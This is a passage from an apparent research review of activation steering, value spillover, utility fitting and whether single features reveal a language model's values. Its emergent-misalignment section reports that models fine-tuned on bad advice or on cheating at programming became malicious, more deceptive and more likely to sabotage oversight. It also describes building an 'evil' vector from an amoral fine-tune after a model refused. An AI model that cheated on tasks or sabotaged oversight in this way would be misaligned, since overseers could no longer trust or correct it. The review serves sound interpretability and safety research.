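Cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, only weakly predicts the side effects of steering. It is the same whether A is steered and B measured or the reverse, but the effects can differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among the pairs where both effects were significant, 18 to 26 per cent had opposite signs like this. Plain cosine similarity explained at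 most 19 per cent of the variation in the effects, and the best variant explained 23 per cent.

Ong and colleagues instead tried to predict what happens to a vector as it passes through later layers. From ordinary, unsteered answers, they learned a matrix W that estimates later activations from earlier ones, and a probe r for each behavior. The forecast is

forecast = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

Suppose a model's activations have two numbers. The generosity vector is (1, 0) and the caution vector is (0, 1), so they are perpendicular and their cosine similarity is zero. Each behavior's probe has the same direction as its vector. If the later layers turn (1, 0) into (1, −0.5) and (0, 1) into (0.3, 1), steering towards generosity should lower caution by 0.5 units, and steering towards caution should raise generosity by 0.3. Perpendicular vectors can therefore affect each other's behaviors, and the two effects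 can have opposite signs.

For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. This is useful, but the advantage over cosine similarity is less clear than one would expect from the mathematics. Cosine similarity was right 66 to 75 per cent of the time on its own largest predictions, and the difference could be due to chance. The new method did rank a vector's side effects better overall, and it also works for behaviors that nobody has managed to steer.

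The forecast was less good at finding the largest effects. It flagged only about a fifth of the effects that were actually in the top tenth. How much a behavior changes depends mainly on the behavior itself, since some behaviors change easily under almost any vector. A list of these sensitive behaviors predicted the size of effects better than the forecast did, but making the list requires having already steered the model many times. A forecast can help a developer decide what to test first, but it can't show that a vector is safe.

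Low similarity between a steering vector and the model's refusal direction doesn't show that steering will leave refusals intact, though some researchers have used it as a sign of this. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this similarity and the measured effect on refusals in all three models. They also cite earlier studies in which steering towards harmless compliance, or just towards an output style, made models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

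### Do side effects follow Schwartz's circle?

When steering one value changes others, some of those changes may be part of holding that value. If models share the circular structure of values that Schwartz's theory describes, steering towards benevolence should also strengthen universalism, which is next to it on the circle, and weaken power, which is opposite. A developer might even be suspicious if these changes didn't occur.

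Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested this with a 20-value version of the theory. They took most of their material from a collection of arguments that people had labelled with the values behind them. They turned each argument into a question with two answers, one expressing the value and a neutral one written by a language model. They then used seven steering methods to produce a vector for each value in two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

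To measure the side effects, the researchers steered the model towards value A and counted how often it picked the answer expressing value B:

T(A, B) = share picked when steering towards A − share picked without steering

Doing this for every pair gives a 20-by-20 table, with 380 entries for the effects of one value on another. These raw numbers are hard to interpret, because some vectors raise almost every score and some values are easy to raise with almost any vector. Abootorabi and colleagues therefore removed the average of each row and each column. In the standard form of this correction,

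corrected T(A, B) = T(A, B) − row average − column average + overall average

Suppose steering towards benevolence makes the model pick answers expressing power 4 percentage points more often. The benevolence vector raises the other values by 9 points on average, power rises by 5 points on average across all vectors, and the average over the whole table is 6. The expected rise is therefore 9 + 5 − 6 = 8 points, and the corrected entry is the actual rise minus the expected one, 4 − 8 = −4. The table would show a negative effect of benevolence on power, even though steering towards benevolence made the model favor power slightly more.

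The corrected effects did follow the circle for some methods. The researchers grouped the pairs by how many steps apart the values were, from 1 to 10, and checked whether the average effect fell steadily with distance. On a scale where 1 means a perfectly steady fall and 0 means no trend, four methods scored between 0.33 and 0.83 in Qwen and between 0.43 and 0.99 in Llama. These methods derive a vector from the difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of answer. Three others, which train a vector directly to make the desired answer more likely, scored only 0.08 to 0.20 in Qwen and below zero in Llama.

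In Qwen, the difference-based methods and the trained vectors worked about equally well on the intended value. The difference-based methods made the model pick the right answer 9.4 to 11.7 points more often, and the trained vectors 5.5 to 9.6 points more often. Measuring only the target would have given little reason to prefer one kind, even though their side effects were quite different. In Llama, three of the difference-based methods raised the target by 17 to 20 points, while none of the trained vectors raised it by more than 7.5, so some of the difference in side effects there may reflect the trained vectors' weaker steering.

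Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that the better vectors lift compatible values and suppress opposing ones. Their correlations support the weaker claim that neighboring values gain more than one would expect from the averages and opposing values gain less. A score of 0.99 also doesn't measure the size of the effects, since tiny effects in the right order would produce the same score. Individual entries are noisy too, because a tenth of the 200 question pairs per value were held back for testing. Each entry therefore rests on about 20 questions, and a single changed answer moves it by 5 points.

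The circular pattern could also come partly from the data. Many of the arguments have several labels. An argument about helping the poor, for example, might be labeled both benevolence and universalism, and vectors built from overlapping examples will resemble each other. When the researchers used more examples with a single label, the match between Qwen's vectors and Schwartz's circle fell from 0.46 to 0.32 for the usual difference-based method, but remained significant. About half of the examples still had several labels, and the researchers rechecked only the directions of the vectors, not the side effects of steering.

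The measurements of side effects also come from base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, the same method's match with the circle was only 0.24. The models people use may therefore have a less orderly pattern of side effects.

### Net steering effect

A developer who serves several groups of users may want to emphasize one value at a time, whatever the theory says about its neighbors. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, proposed a measure for this purpose. A judge compares a steered answer with an unsteered answer to the same question and decides which puts more emphasis on a given value. The target effect is how often the steered answer wins on the intended value, and the spillover is how often it wins on the others, on average. Then

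net steering effect = target effect − spillover

Suppose responses steered with a generosity vector win 72 per cent of comparisons on generosity and 61 per cent of those on honesty, caution and fairness. Since 50 per cent means no change, generosity has risen by 22 points and the other values by 11. Half of the rise in generosity is therefore a general increase, which leaves a net steering effect of 11 points.

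Vectors with different effects can get the same score on this measure. A vector that wins 61 per cent on generosity and 50 per cent on everything else also scores 11, although it has no side effects. So does a vector that wins 50 per cent on generosity and 39 per cent on the rest, although it hasn't made the model more generous and has made it less honest, less cautious and less fair.

Pan and colleagues also proposed a way to reduce spillover. They start from the overlap between the steering directions. Take two values with directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Adding d₁ moves the activations by 1 unit along the first direction but also by 0.6 along the second. To cancel this, they calculate the overlap between every pair of directions, put the results in a table called the Gram matrix, and use its inverse to choose how much of each direction to add. Here this gives

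1.5625 × d₁ − 0.9375 × d₂ = (1, −0.75)

The resulting vector still extends 1 unit along d₁, but its component along d₂ is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 0, so it no longer overlaps with d₂.

They tested the method on 200 questions about climate change, with four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. In Llama-3.2-3B, the correction raised the net steering effect of their main type of vector from 5.9 to 14.0 points. The table shows where the increase came from.

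| Vector | Target effect | Spillover | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main type, uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 |
| Main type, corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 |
| Principal component, uncorrected | 53.3% | 49.6% | 3.7 |
| Principal component, corrected | 57.5% | 49.5% | 7.8 |

For the main type, the target effect rose by only 1.6 points. Most of the improvement came from a drop in spillover, from close to 50 per cent to well below it. The corrected vector made the model emphasise the other three values less than it would have without steering. This is useful to someone who wants one value to stand out, but it is still a side effect. A developer who wants more generosity without changing honesty may prefer the second type of vector, which has a lower net effect but leaves the other values almost unchanged.

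Steering can also fail on the target value, which the averages don't show. When Pan and colleagues used the corrected main vector to steer towards duties to future generations, the steered answers won only 48.8 per cent of comparisons on that value. The net effect was still positive, at 2.7 points, because the other values fell further.

It is also unclear whether overlapping directions caused the spillover. Directions from probes hardly overlapped, yet their spillover was 49.7 per cent, almost the same as for the main type, which overlapped heavily, before correction. This fits Ong and colleagues' finding that the similarity of two vectors poorly predicts side effects. The correction improved every type of vector the researchers tried it on, including in larger models, though the gains in those models were smaller. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best corrected vector reached 6.0 points. The correction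 seemed to matter more when there were more values. With eight or ten, uncorrected steering raised the other values more than the intended one, while corrected steering still favored the intended value.

Pan and colleagues suggest that a developer who steers a single value could include directions for other values that need protection. For generosity, these might be honesty and caution. This is sensible, but it protects only the values the developer lists, and only along the directions already found for them. The developer also has to decide which changes to prevent. If concern for strangers is part of what we mean by generosity, holding it fixed would prevent some of the intended change as well as the side effect.

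### Does steering beat a prompt once side effects count?

Telling a model to emphasize a value can also have side effects, so a fair comparison with steering has to measure them for both methods. On the climate questions, the instruction gave a net steering effect of 16.9 points, compared with 14.0 for the best corrected vector, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Combining the instruction with corrected steering gave 27.7 points, so the two may work better together than alone.

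Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, made a much broader comparison. They evaluated 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two sizes of Gemma-2. A judge rated how clearly each answer expressed a target concept, from 0 to 2. For side effects, the researchers measured fluency, relevance to the question, knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias, resistance to attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, and refusal of harmless requests, among other things. They defined each side effect as

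loss = score without steering − score with steering

and averaged 11 of these losses after putting them on a common scale. Existing studies had usually covered only a few such measures. An early example is a 2024 case study from Anthropic on features related to social bias, which Yang and colleagues cite as evidence that steering one concept can unintentionally alter others.

No activation steering method made the model express the target more strongly than a good prompt did without also causing larger side effects on average. The best-known exception on narrower tests was A-PSR, which learns a direction and adjusts its strength for each token. It had beaten prompting on measures similar to AxBench's, but it lost that advantage when the wider set of side effects was counted. Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the damage.

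The table gives some results for the smaller model on questions in English and four other languages. Loss of relevance is on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in target concept (English) | Loss of relevance (English) | Loss of relevance (other languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Fixed instruction | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
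| Difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The last row is the most relevant to values, because Sun and Zhang built their altruism vector in essentially this way. That method had a weak effect on the target relative to how much relevance the answers lost, and the loss more than doubled when the questions weren't in English. For most methods, the intended effect carried over to other languages fairly well, but the side effects grew. A developer who tests a vector only in English could therefore miss that it makes answers worse in Spanish or Korean, even if it still has the intended effect there.

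The comparison doesn't show that prompting is always preferable. Only steering and fine-tuning reached the highest levels of concept expression, and a developer might accept some damage to reach those levels. The conclusion also depends on weighting the 11 losses equally, but a hospital might care far more about truthfulness than about mathematics. Most of the target concepts came from labels for sparse autoencoder features, so many are topics rather than values. Forcing an unrelated topic into an answer about cooking will almost certainly make the answer less relevant, but caution or kindness can fit into most answers, so steering a value might do less harm than these figures suggest.

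At low strengths, some vectors slightly improved the model's performance on tasks unrelated to the target. When Yang and colleagues reversed the direction of those vectors, the improvements disappeared or turned into losses, which suggests that they depended on the vectors' direction and not just on a small disturbance to the model. The improvements still indicate that these vectors change more than the one value a developer is trying to set.

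## How do single features relate to a model's values as a whole?

Most of the experiments so far changed one feature or one vector at a time. Someone who wants to know whether a model has good values is asking a broader question, and it takes an argument to get from a feature to an answer. For generosity, the argument might go like this:

1. The feature influences how much the model gives in a test.
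2. The same feature influences its choices in other situations that involve sharing.
3. Nothing else in the model overrides the feature in those situations.
4. Therefore, the model values generosity.

Steering Llama and Qwen provided good evidence that such features can influence how much a model gives in a test. But a feature can have a strong effect when a researcher amplifies it even if the model doesn't otherwise need it, as was the case with the preference vector in Gemma. To support the argument, a feature must matter when nobody is altering the activations.

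Whether the same feature works in other situations is less clear. The generosity vectors carried over to related games, but nobody has tested them on sharing credit for a piece of work. The claim that nothing overrides the feature is the hardest to test because it concerns everything else in the model, including its other values.

### When generosity conflicts with honesty

Suppose a customer asks for a refund after the deadline, and a customer service model can grant it only by entering a false date. As a simplification, imagine that the model scores each option by adding up what it cares about:

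score = (weight of generosity × generosity) + (weight of honesty × honesty)

Granting the refund scores 3 for generosity and −2 for honesty, while refusing scores 0 for both. A model that gives generosity a weight of 1 and honesty a weight of 0.5 gets a total of 3 − 1 = 2 for granting the refund, so it enters the false date. Another model with the same weight for generosity but a weight of 2 for honesty gets 3 − 4 = −1, so it refuses.

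These two models have different priorities, but they would give away the same amount in the Dictator Game, where honesty isn't at stake, and a perfect generosity feature would give the same reading in both. If the company has also told the model not to grant late refunds, the result depends on how much weight the model gives to instructions. Real models may not add up scores at all, and some values may work as fixed limits, such as never entering a false date. In that case, too, we couldn't tell from the generosity feature what the model does when values conflict.

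Researchers can estimate some priorities from choices. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare different numbers of lives in different countries, and fitted a curve to the utility of N lives in each country:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

If a is 1 for two countries and b is 0.5 for one and 2.8 for the other, ten lives in the first have a utility of 2.3 + 0.5 = 2.8, the same as one life in the second. They found roughly this exchange rate in OpenAI's GPT-4o, between ten lives in the United States and one in Japan. They note that asking the model directly about such a preference may produce a denial.

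The exact rate is sensitive to errors in b because the curve is logarithmic. In this example, an error of 0.7 would double or halve the rate. But the method does measure how much of one thing the model would give up for another, which a single feature doesn't capture.

### Do a model's choices form one system?

If a model's preferences fit together, learning some of them would help us predict the rest. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models and found that the larger ones had more consistent preferences. Larger models were more decisive, and the largest had circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples. The utility that larger models assigned to a gamble was also closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results.

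Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activations for that outcome. In larger models, these probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

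This is good evidence that the choices have an overall order, but the order could come from a model's knowledge of what people generally want rather than from its own values. The 500 outcomes include receiving a kayak, receiving 500,000 dollars and an asteroid devastating the Earth. A model with that knowledge could rank many of these consistently, and larger models have more of it. The utilities of larger models also resembled each other more closely, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is a result of overlapping training data. The models might have learned common values from that data, or only a common understanding of human preferences.

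A model can also rank options consistently while the strength of its preferences varies. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with a stated average return and risk. All twelve were averse to risk and ranked the investments consistently. But the strength of a model's preference could change when an option was moved to another place in the list or when a third, clearly worse investment was added.

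In the standard model of choice that they use, the odds between two options depend only on those two options:

P(A) / P(B) = exp((u(A) − u(B)) / τ)

Here u is the score the model gives to an option's label, and τ, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. Suppose a model picks A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, so the odds are 4 to 1. After someone adds a bad option C, it picks A 54 per cent of the time, B 36 per cent and C 10 per cent. The model still prefers A to B, but the odds are now only 3 to 2. If A and B had been almost equally attractive, a shift of this size could have reversed the preference. Conflicts between values can be that close, so the same model might put honesty first in one version of a dilemma and generosity first in another.

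Training can change a model's whole ranking of options without anyone identifying a feature. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would. Another language model played the assembly's members, whose profiles were drawn from US census data. Agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, and the model's political bias also fell. However, when asked open questions, Llama named its highest-utility option 36.6 per cent of the time before this training and 30.0 per cent afterwards. So even an accurate ranking does not reliably predict what a model of this size will say when the choice is less structured.

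### A few features behind broad misbehavior

The strongest case for inferring broad values from single features comes from a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause in GPT-4o's activations, which they had access to at OpenAI. They reproduced the effect by fine-tuning the model on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to measure how much more active each feature became after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that might bring out malicious answers. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features that had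 risen most, and kept the ten that caused the most misbehavior while leaving at least 90 per cent of answers coherent.

The strongest of the ten, the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. It is also active on prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards by giving it a character to play. Several others respond to sarcasm. Adding these features made GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting them reduced misbehavior in the fine-tuned models.

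Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including bad ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits. If this is right, a single persona feature can affect many values at once, which would make it much easier to relate single features to the model's values as a whole.

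The toxic persona feature also revealed changes that the usual test missed. It became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored zero for misalignment. Misbehavior appeared only when the share reached somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the usual test too, but in other tests it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A developer could therefore use the feature's activity as an early warning.

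Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of bad behaviors, and no single feature's effect matched any of these mixtures. For example, steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce more factual errors.

Some of the change came from features that had become less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, describes one that is normally most active just before the model starts answering as an assistant. Restoring it reduced misbehavior to below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models without making them incoherent. Suppressing features of this kind in the original GPT-4o often caused little misbehavior. They seem to protect against misalignment, whereas the toxic persona feature drives it. Monitoring only the toxic persona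 feature would therefore miss part of the change.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models. They fine-tuned each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, then asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the answers were misaligned, so the training had made a bad character appear more often, but not in every answer.

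They then steered models that had been fine-tuned on good answers, using features with suspicious labels such as manipulation or sarcasm. The table gives the highest misalignment rate that any one feature caused while at most 10 per cent of answers were incoherent.

| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% |
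| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% |

One feature in Gemma 3 caused far more misbehavior than fine-tuning on bad answers, which reached 35 per cent at most, but the best feature in Qwen had less effect than any of the fine-tuning. Only a fifth of the features worked, even though all had promising labels. Random features from the same shortlists almost never worked, which is good evidence that the labels carried some information. However, the averages Vetter and colleagues report for this comparison exclude Gemma 3, where the effect was largest.

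How strongly a feature could cause misalignment was also a poor predictor of its role in an already misaligned model. Subtracting the strongest features in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to correct the fine-tuned models across all three subjects. These features could produce a bad character, but the characters that fine-tuning had brought out apparently depended on other features.

Making a feature more active through training wasn't enough to produce coherent misbehavior either. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the web documents that activated each feature most strongly, and the feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. But when they tested human-written documents for three of the features, in raw and cleaned-up form, the models mostly became incoherent and showed little coherent misbehavior. Training on questions and answers that a language model wrote on the same themes produced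 more misalignment, up to 10.4 per cent in Gemma 3.

It is also unclear how lasting these changes are. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misbehavior by fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples, some from an unrelated subject. If this suggests that the model never really acquired bad values, then it also counts against the model's earlier good values, since a few thousand bad examples had been enough to displace the assistant's good behavior.

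### Preferred outcomes don't improve the work

If fitted utilities describe a model's values as a whole, they should matter outside the choices used to fit them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests this with the competition described earlier, in which a sponsor promises to fund an outcome if the model's work wins. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. Some outcomes were political policies, and others were saving the lives of animals or of people from a particular country or religion.

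The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices but had no clear effect on the quality of the work. The table shows how often judges preferred the work done under the changed prompt, excluding ties.

| Change to the prompt | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| An added appeal to do well | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
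| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in the model's role | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The confidence interval allows an average advantage of at most 4 points for preferred outcomes. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote their essays. The appeal to do well did improve the models' work, and the judges detected the improvement. The judges were language models, but length can be measured without them. The appeal lengthened the failure reports by 66 words on average, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two.

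One could object that this tests incentives and not values. A good translator may care deeply about which charity gets a donation and still translate equally well for both. The models might also have a broader value, such as doing good work for everyone, that keeps their other preferences from affecting quality. Or they might not believe in the sponsor. The appeal to do well doesn't rule out these explanations, because it works as an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions.

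Another possible explanation, though at most a partial one, is that the preferences only break ties. If a model values lives in two countries almost equally, the small difference could decide a forced choice without making the model work harder for the preferred country. But this doesn't explain why even the chance to save 1,000 people didn't produce better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

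On Stalnaker's dispositional account, the result is evidence that the models didn't want these outcomes, because a model that wanted them should have written something more likely to win. But this holds only if the models accepted that better work would make the outcomes more likely, which the experiment didn't check.

The models did worse work when the prompt promised a harmful outcome than when it promised no outcome, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. The harmful outcomes involved causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose. A general aversion to harm may therefore influence effort even though finer rankings don't. The weaker work may instead have been a mild form of refusal that the models had learned for such topics, without any concern for the result.

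Preferences may also affect what a model recommends more than how hard it works. The paper cites a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A developer worried about biased advice should therefore take fitted utilities seriously. But the experiment rules out the assumption that a ranking that predicts choices will guide everything else the model does.

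### An audit of 53 traits

Researchers can also study a model's values as a whole by testing many traits in the same model. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They made a vector for each trait much as Sun and Zhang had done for altruism, and used a language model to score from 0 to 100 how strongly ordinary and steered answers showed the trait.

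A trait counts as natural, or a default, if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 points when steered at full strength. It is steerable if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10 points. The rest are intractable, either because steering barely increases them or because the researchers couldn't make a vector for them.

| Type of trait | Qwen3-8B: default / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: default / steerable / intractable |
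|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17 traits) | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General style and personality (19) | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Primary school teacher (8) | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Agent carrying out tasks (9) | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

The general row for gpt-oss-20b leaves out "evil", which needed a different method. Both models' defaults included empathy, patience and being ethical. Exaggeration was the most steerable trait in both, and hallucination and sycophancy also responded strongly. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged 7 of the 17 clinician traits desirable, including all six defaults. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the defaults follow the norms that developers trained the models towards, while steering mostly brings out departures from those norms.

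Some of this pattern follows from the scoring, because a trait that already scores 95 can gain only 5 points and will always count as a default. Zeng and colleagues didn't systematically steer in the negative direction, so they can't say how easily someone could weaken these defaults. That would matter more to a developer than whether an ethical model can become more ethical. The scores for "ethical" are also based on what the models wrote about hypothetical tasks, which may differ from what they would do in real ones.

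The map is provisional for other reasons too. The judge was gpt-oss-20b, so that model scored its own answers, and the study included no comparison with random vectors. The two models differed most on general traits, but they also differ in size and training, so the cause of that gap is unclear.

### What happens when two traits combine

Zeng and colleagues then tested all 171 pairs of the general traits in Qwen3-8B by adding two vectors at once. They call a pair constructive if both traits still scored at least 50 and neither lost more than 20 points compared with steering it alone. In a dominant pair, one trait persisted at the other's expense. In a destructive pair, both lost more than 20 points. The last row of the table is derived from their totals.

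| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two defaults | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A default and a steerable trait | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

If steering effects simply added up, every pair should have been constructive, but almost two-thirds weren't. This goes beyond spillover, because a vector that worked well alone could stop working when the researchers added another. Some of the collapses may simply be due to the length of the combined vector. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length add up to one about 1.4 times as long as either, which might damage the output whatever the traits were. Steering with one vector at 1.4 times the strength would test this. Still, none of the 48 mixed pairs collapsed, while a third of the steerable pairs did.

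The "evil" trait is an example of something overriding a vector. gpt-oss-20b refused to write the evil examples needed for the method, so the researchers made the vector from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral. Adding it to the original model raised the average evil score to as much as 61.6. So failing to find a direction in the original model was not evidence that the model couldn't behave this way.

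But the original model still refused some of the time. In these cases, its written reasoning moved towards harmful content, then flagged this and returned to the safety policy. The vector was active throughout, so a reading along it would have been high whether the model complied or refused. Using the vector to measure the model's values would therefore have missed the process that determined whether it refused.

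### What would a claim about the whole model need?

A claim about a model's values as a whole would have to cover the contexts in which people use it. Suppose a developer randomly samples 300 real conversations in which generosity and honesty conflict, and the model puts honesty first in all of them. If the model failed to do so in 1 per cent of such conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in the sample would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, but that could still mean thousands of failures in a million such conversations.

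This calculation applies only to conversations like those in the sample. The preference vector's readings changed with the persona, so a user who brings out another persona could get different priorities. Repeating the same question doesn't help much either. The tests of emergent misalignment in open models used 240 answers to only eight questions.

The claim would also have to account for how features interact. Fifty-three traits form 1,378 pairs and 23,426 groups of three, and the 2.1 million features in OpenAI's autoencoder form about 2.2 trillion pairs. Nobody can test all of these, but most features are inactive at any moment, and many combinations have nothing to do with values. A more realistic plan would start with the conflicts that matter in a particular use. For a model that handles refunds, researchers could vary generosity, honesty and obedience to the company together, and check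 whether their order of priority changes.

Finally, features leave part of the activations unexplained, up to 35 per cent of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet. Even a small unexplained part can change a decision, because variance measures only how much the activations vary. In the toy model, the activation was (2.5, 3.1, 2.2), and the sharing and money features rebuilt it as (2.4, 3.2, 2.0). Suppose the model admits a mistake only when the third number is above 2.1. It would admit the mistake with the original activation but not with the rebuilt one, so its honesty would depend on the part the features missed.

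To find such cases, researchers could replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and check whether the model's priorities change. If they do, the dictionary is missing something that affects them. The test would need prompts in which values conflict, because an autoencoder could preserve how much the model gives in the Dictator Game and still lose whatever makes it choose honesty over generosity.
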